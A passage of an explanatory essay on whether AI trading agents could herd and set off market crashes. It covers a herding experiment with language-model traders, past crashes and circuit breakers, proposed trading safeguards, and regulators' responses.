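Eight traders take turns trading an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. Each trader can see what the earlier traders did and can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of every trade, sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far.

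Suppose the first trader sees white. The asset is now worth 70 on average, which is more than the opening price of 50, so the trader buys. The market maker infers the white signal and raises the price to 70. If the next trader sees blue, the two signals cancel out and the asset is worth 50 again on average, so that trader should sell at 70. Because the price always includes whatever earlier trades revealed, copying those trades is never profitable.

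Herding can be profitable if the price responds slowly. In another version of the game, the market maker thinks there is only a 15 percent chance of any news and assumes most trades are random. By the study's formulas, two purchases in a row then raise the price only to about 58. A trader with a signal knows there is news and gives those purchases more weight. Even after a blue signal, that trader should value the asset at about 69, ignore the signal and buy. Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stays at 50, where following the crowd is profitable once purchases and sales differ by two.

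The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, all of which are old by the standards of late 2026. They had each agent give its decision for both a white and a blue signal, to see when it would disregard its own information.

| How the price responds to trades | People who followed their own signal | AI agents that followed their own signal | AI agents that herded when told it would pay |
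|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 46% | 61% | Herding never pays |
| Slowly | 51% | 97% | 47% |
| Not at all | Not tested on the professionals | Over 99% | At least 44% |

Without special instructions, the AI agents ignored their signals, making the same trade whatever they showed, in at most 9 percent of decisions. People did so in about 20 percent of theirs. When the AI agents ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

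That contrarian trading came from a mistake. In most of their written explanations, the agents valued the asset at 70 or 30 from the signal alone and ignored what other traders had done. In one session, four sales in a row helped push the price down to 15.52. An agent with a blue signal then bought because it thought the asset was worth 30, overlooking the bad news that the sales implied.

Rickards says that there are no contrarians among the robots, but these language models bought into a falling market. That is only limited reassurance, because buying in a real slump could be an expensive mistake, and any firm that noticed its model doing so would try to correct it.

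### When the models did herd

Hansen and Lee tried a similar correction by telling the agents when herding would be profitable. When the price moved slowly, herding was the best choice in 82 percent of decisions, and the agents now herded in 47 percent of all decisions. Their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. A firm that trains its models for profit therefore has a strong incentive to make them herd, although it will not have a researcher to tell them when herding is profitable. More capable models might also infer, without being told, that other people's trades carry information, and then the reassuring results for these four models would not last.

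Herding that is profitable for the traders is no safer for everyone else. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that whether the herd was rational makes no difference to a measure of the worst losses.

Hansen and Lee also tested whether the colours of the signals affected the agents' decisions. Showing good news in green and bad news in red made little difference. When they reversed the colours, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, and Llama 3 sometimes followed the herd. One Llama agent was willing to buy at 99 on a bad signal, partly because others had been buying. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected, so more advanced models may not have this weakness. The errors are still a reason for caution about how AI traders would act in a crisis that changed the meaning of familiar signals.

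Raising the stakes had little effect on the agents. They behaved much the same whether a lira was worth nothing or £1 million, and even when the instructions described them as partly driven by greed and fear. But the agents had nothing to lose in this game. They traded without borrowed money, no lender could force them to sell, and the market maker never ran out of cash. The experiment therefore leaves out the shortage of buyers that Rickards's crash mostly depends on.

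Hansen and Lee also define herding more narrowly than Gensler and the FSB do. They count only agents that ignore their own information to follow others, and they leave out the danger that many firms will use similar models. One of their results still hints at that danger. In one round, every Claude 3.5 agent chose not to trade on a blue signal at a price of 30. The agents weren't copying one another, but they ran the same model and made the same decision. Random signals made the agents' trades differ in the game, and a market in which everyone receives the same news would lack that protection.

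Hansen and Lee describe a study of price forecasts, *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), in which language models gave less varied answers than people. They say their own results show a similar pattern. They also cite work by Lee and colleagues which found that language models prefer the shares of large companies and contrarian strategies. If many investors acted on the preference for large companies, they would end up owning the same shares, even if each also favored betting against the crowd.

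### Markets made up of AI traders

Several research teams have let AI traders set prices among themselves, which comes closer to the situation Rickards and the regulators fear. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded in an auction that economists have long used to study bubbles among people. The agents showed pronounced biases, perhaps because they had learned from human-written text, and those biases together produced patterns familiar from human markets. The researchers also steadied the market by changing the agents' instructions, and they suggested that regulators might one day require such changes.

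An earlier experiment had a different result. Hansen and Lee report that the AI traders in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) kept prices near the asset's true value. The traders could calculate that value directly because they had full information about dividends and interest rates. Investors in a panic rarely have such complete information.

The IMF describes a simulation by Fan, Pelger and Yu in which the traders were programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. One well-informed program held an eighth of the market's buying power, and less informed programs shared the rest equally. With only two less informed programs, the well-informed one was most likely to start a self-reinforcing trend that became a small bubble. As their number grew, the price became harder for it to manipulate and moved closer to the asset's true value. This gives some support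 to Gensler's preference for a market with many independent models, although the programs also differed in how much information they had.

The Bank of England is working with institutions abroad on its own simulations. In an April letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that the aim is to find the conditions under which AI agents herd and so worsen a period of stress. The work may also explore whether giving agents goals that take account of the public interest would help. The letter gives no results. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reports that, as of October, no experiment had tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

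## Past crashes and the safeguards each side proposes

Without such experiments, past crashes are the closest available test of Rickards's claim that circuit breakers fail once machines do the trading. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he argues that a halt is meant to give people time to talk, which computers do not do. Halts have a mixed record, and their clearest success came in a heavily automated market.

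### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6 percent. Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which funds used computer models to limit their losses by selling index futures as prices fell. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady reported in 1988 that portfolio insurers did about 40 percent of that day's futures trading, excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Other institutions guessed what the insurers would have to sell next and sold ahead of them.

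This crash is the closest historical match to Rickards's mechanism. Nothing malfunctioned, and a rule that made sense for one fund did damage when many funds followed it. But the crash also counts against one of his premises, because the New York Stock Exchange specialists, whose disappearance he regrets, were still working then. They bought heavily, but some ran short of money and some ended up selling.

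New York had no market-wide circuit breaker on the day of the 1987 crash, so we cannot tell from that crash whether one would have worked. The exchanges adopted the first one in 1988, on the task force's advice. Under the current rules, trading stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, stops again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent.

### May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the worst of the fall to a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

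High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The inquiry found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

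The five-second pause was too short for anyone to call potential buyers, so it worked without the conversation that Rickards thinks a halt needs. In *Selling Spirals*, Frazier (2024) credits human intervention with recovering the roughly $1 trillion the market lost, but futures prices began to recover after the automatic pause.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms' systems had stopped on their own when prices moved too far, which removed buyers, and a few shares sold for a penny. Pausing trading for everyone at once can therefore avoid the harm done when firms stop one by one. The pause was also more likely to work than the one in *MoneyGPT*, because no new disaster had caused the plunge and buyers had good reason to return. In Rickards's scenario, everybody believes the forged speech, and a fifteen-minute halt only gives the forgers time to confirm it.

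### Knight Capital and March 2020

Rickards also cites the trading firm Knight Capital. He says that some seven or eight years ago Knight's system flooded the market with sell orders and nobody could find the kill switch, perhaps because the person who had it had the day off. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm gives a different account. By 1 August 2012, Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and that day an old function on the eighth started running again. Over 45 minutes, the system made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

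Knight Capital's faulty software left the firm with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made matters worse. The SEC blamed weak controls and the lack of a plan for such an incident. Knight lost more than $460 million, but the wider market barely moved. The case supports the use of kill switches but offers little support for Rickards's thesis, because the software was not doing what Knight intended.

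The market-wide circuit breaker had a much harder test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It stopped American share trading four times, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7 percent.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500's fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

In Rickards's story, the market goes from a 7 percent loss to a 13 percent loss within a minute of reopening. In March 2020, daily losses never reached 13 percent, although algorithms already handled much of the trading. On three of the four days with halts, the index still closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A working group of exchanges and trading firms, which had a stake in the answer, concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found little sign of investors rushing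 to sell as the 7 percent mark approached. The Federal Reserve's emergency support for markets probably did more to stop the slide than any halt.

Rickards could find better support in China. In January 2016, Chinese authorities introduced a rule that halted trading for fifteen minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, the first halt came within fifteen minutes of the opening, and the market reached the 7 percent limit within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Individual investors did most of the trading in Chinese shares, so the rule itself is a more likely cause than automated trading. The two limits were so close together that anyone who feared being locked in had to sell immediately.

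None of these crashes involved anything like today's AI models. The programs of 1987 and 2010 followed fixed instructions, and in 2020 people sold out of fear. The cases show that simple programs can all sell at once, and that a trading pause can work on them. They don't show how AI agents would respond to a pause. An agent that reads the news could use five seconds to check a rumour, which no program of 2010 could have done, or it could reach the same wrong conclusion as every other agent.

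### A crash with a date

In a press release of 23 January 2025, carried by The Manila Times (2025), Rickards's newsletter publisher, Paradigm Press, named 11 April 2025 as a critical date on which an "AI Doom Loop" could set off a historic collapse. The release described a 20 percent fall within two hours and then another 20 percent. It was promotional material that advertised the book, promised details of "hidden insurance programs" and gave no reason for choosing the April date.

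On 11 April the S&P 500 rose 1.8 percent. That month's sell-off had come a week earlier, when the index lost about 10.5 percent in the two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April. It gained 9.5 percent on 9 April, when Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. Investors were reacting to a publicly announced policy, and the circuit breaker never tripped. The missed date discredits the marketing more than Rickards's argument about similar systems, because that argument gives no reason to expect a crash on a particular day.

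One episode that month did resemble the scenario in *MoneyGPT*. On 7 April a false report that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs spread on social media, and CNBC aired it. The S&P 500 swung from a loss of more than 4 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent, then fell back when the White House denied the story. Frazier describes a similar case from 2024, when a typing error in the results of the ride-hailing company Lyft made an expected improvement in profitability look ten times too large. Trading algorithms bought quickly, and the shares rose 60 percent before people noticed the mistake. Both cases support Rickards's claim that markets act on false news before anyone has checked it. But the errors were short-lived because someone with authority could correct them, and his scenario depends on that person being out of reach all morning.

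### Filling only part of each order

Rickards proposes partial execution. He compares a crash to driving on ice, where a driver who slams on the brakes skids and one who taps them keeps control. Once the market had fallen by a certain percentage, the exchange would fill only half of each sell order and queue the rest, so someone selling 1,000 shares would sell 500 at first. After a deeper fall, it would fill only a tenth. He told Makori that the plan was "not a perfect solution" but better than the present one.

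It has advantages over a halt because prices stay visible, a seller who urgently needs cash gets some of it, and buyers can start buying at once. In the earlier example of ten funds, each sale lowered the price by 3 points, the triggers were 3 points apart, and the selling continued until the price had fallen 35 percent. If the exchange fills only half of the first fund's order, the fall goes from 5 to 6.5 percent, which is short of the second fund's trigger at 8 percent, and the chain stops.

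But the other half of the order is still in the queue. If no new buyers have arrived by the time it goes through, the fall still reaches 8 percent and the second fund sells. Partial execution, like a halt, allows more time for buyers to arrive. It may also discourage them, because a buyer who can see a long queue of unsold shares has good reason to wait for a lower price.

Investors would also adapt by offering more shares than they want to sell. A fund that wants to sell 1,000 shares and expects to sell half of what it offers can offer 2,000. At the next stage it would offer 10,000. If every fund did this, each would sell as much as before and the rationing would achieve nothing. Brokers could check that their clients own the shares they offer, but large funds use several brokers, and a fund betting on a fall sells borrowed shares.

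Selling early is harder to prevent. If rationing starts at 7 percent, a fund that had planned to sell after an 8 percent fall does better to sell at 6 percent, while its whole order can still go through. Funds with triggers of 8, 11 and 14 percent would all have the same reason to move them to just under 7. The rule would then make varied triggers, which might have stopped the chain, nearly identical. Trading halts also give investors a reason to sell early, as China found, and AI systems might notice it faster than people would.

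Albert "Pete" Kyle, an economist who worked on the Brady inquiry, has proposed a rule that avoids this problem. As Frazier describes it, each order would state a quantity and a maximum speed, and the exchange would carry out the order gradually, over as much as a whole day. Because the rule would always apply, traders would have no threshold to beat. It might also have restrained the program that sold so fast in May 2010. The drawback is that it would slow everyone who needs to trade quickly on an ordinary day.

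### What the officials recommend

The IMF had been recommending changes for sixteen months when Makori asked Rickards in February 2026 whether anyone was dealing with the danger, and he answered, "Not really." The IMF wanted regulators and exchanges to consider whether circuit breakers needed new settings for AI-driven crashes, but warned that poorly designed circuit breakers can make prices more volatile. It also suggested testing trading algorithms in controlled environments to see how they behave in extreme conditions.

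The IMF's advice on margin, the money investors must put up as security when they trade on credit, may matter more. The IMF asked regulators, exchanges and clearing houses (the firms that stand between buyers and sellers) to check that margins would be adequate if AI moved prices quickly. It also wanted work on procyclical margin rules, which require more money just as prices fall and so force investors to sell. Rickards's trader lost a $200,000 stake when $10 million of government notes fell 2 percent. If the rules had required $500,000 from the start, the trader would have had $300,000 left and no need to sell. A higher initial margin gives this protection whether a person or a machine is trading, and it doesn't rely on anyone spotting the crash in time, but it makes trading more expensive in calm markets.

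The IMF wanted hedge funds and other non-bank investors to identify themselves and report information relevant to AI. Each large trader would have a unique identifier so that regulators could follow its activity. Financial institutions would also map the data, models and suppliers they depend on. Because funds guard such details closely, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has proposed that institutions send regulators encrypted information that shows where the market as a whole is heading without revealing any one institution's plans.

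The FSB has concentrated on monitoring. Its October 2025 report offered indicators that national authorities could use to track AI adoption and dependence on a few suppliers, and suggested ways to fill gaps in the data. According to Business Quarter, the FSB has since drawn up 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. The FSB cannot compel anyone to follow them. Most of them also concern the conduct of a single firm, so many well-run firms could still sell at the same time.

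The Bank of England has come closest to discussing a special brake for AI. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' forum in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could slow or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. She said the Bank's joint simulations could explore the idea, but she did not propose it. In September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

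Breeden's wording covers faulty models, whereas Rickards worries about models that work. A switch that turned off only AI traders would also remove any that were buying, much as firms' own systems removed buyers in May 2010. The switch might therefore need to stop all traders, which would make it a circuit breaker.

The Bank already runs exercises that suit this problem better than tests of one firm at a time. They have several rounds, so each participant learns what the others have done and responds. A fund might discover, for example, that the buyers it was counting on were planning to sell. Breeden wants more of these exercises and thinks AI could help run them, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system. In November, Business Quarter reported, the Bank's FPC added that safeguards should increase as firms give AI agents more authority.

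### The charge of waiting to see

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called for stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year. Designation would let financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

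Breeden rejected the charge in her reply of 1 April. She listed guidance on model risk, surveys, meetings with firms and work with foreign regulators. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was analysing a range of AI scenarios, which would feed into its wider tests. She acknowledged that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and was still gathering evidence.

Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, was pleased that the Bank was acting "to some extent" but perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The minister, Lucy Rigby, expected the first decisions on suppliers during 2026.

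The financial news service GlobalCapital also used the word "reactive" in its headline *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. The criticism is partly fair, because most of the measures Breeden listed were studies and consultations, and none would slow a sell-off tomorrow. Commons reported that Hall had told the same committee in October 2025 that if the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators. That order is reasonable while few firms let AI decide their trades, but it would be far too slow once a crash had begun. The delay over suppliers is harder to defend, because firms already depend on them and the legal powers already exist.

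### The SEC's abandoned rule

In July 2023, the US SEC under Gensler proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, a term broad enough to include AI. The rule dealt with conflicts of interest, although commentators often link it to Gensler's warnings about a crash. If a broker's app nudged customers to trade more often because the broker earned money on each trade, the broker would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect. The rule would not have stopped a large number of brokers from giving their customers the same honest advice to sell.

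Gensler himself distinguished between the two problems. In a webinar reported in FedScoop's *SEC Chair Gensler sounds alarm on risks of large AI-fueled financial models*, he called the monoculture a "horizontal" challenge, meaning that it cuts across the whole financial sector, and said that financial regulators would have no authority over the large AI models themselves. He wanted a diversity of models and data sources but offered no rule that would ensure it. The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful. According to Frazier, Cowen expects the number of models to grow and trading strategies to diversify with them. Frazier thinks this requires a policy to keep the AI industry competitive.

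The conflict-of-interest rule met strong opposition, including from more than a dozen members of Congress, who complained that its definition of technology was vague enough to cover spreadsheets. In June 2025, after Gensler had left, the SEC withdrew it along with more than a dozen other proposals. Investors lost a possible protection against apps that put a firm's interests ahead of theirs, but the withdrawal did not weaken defences against herding.

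### Advice to savers

Public rules try to make a crash less likely or less severe, and Rickards also tells individuals how to come through one. In the February 2026 interview, he advised owning different kinds of assets, because even fifty different shares tend to fall together in a panic. He recommends a mix of shares, cash, government notes, land or housing, and about 10 percent in gold, held as physical metal in safe storage so that owners can still get to it if a bank fails or an exchange closes. He earns money from a newsletter and books that promote gold, which is a reason to check the advice but doesn't make it wrong.

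Most of Rickards's mix is conventional, but the gold does less than the story suggests unless its price soars. A saver with 90 percent in shares and 10 percent in gold loses 18 percent overall when shares fall 20 percent and gold stays level. Gold would have to rise by 180 percent to make up the loss, so the cash and government notes in the mix matter more. Gold also doesn't always rise in a panic. It fell by more than 10 percent in mid-March 2020, when investors were selling whatever they could to raise cash, though it reached a record that August.

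Buying gold does nothing to prevent a crash, and if everyone sold shares to buy it on the same day, they would cause one. Holding cash could help, because savers who already have it are under less pressure to sell. Rickards says that when prices collapse, "the person with cash can go shopping", and if enough savers did so, they would be the buyers missing from his scenario.
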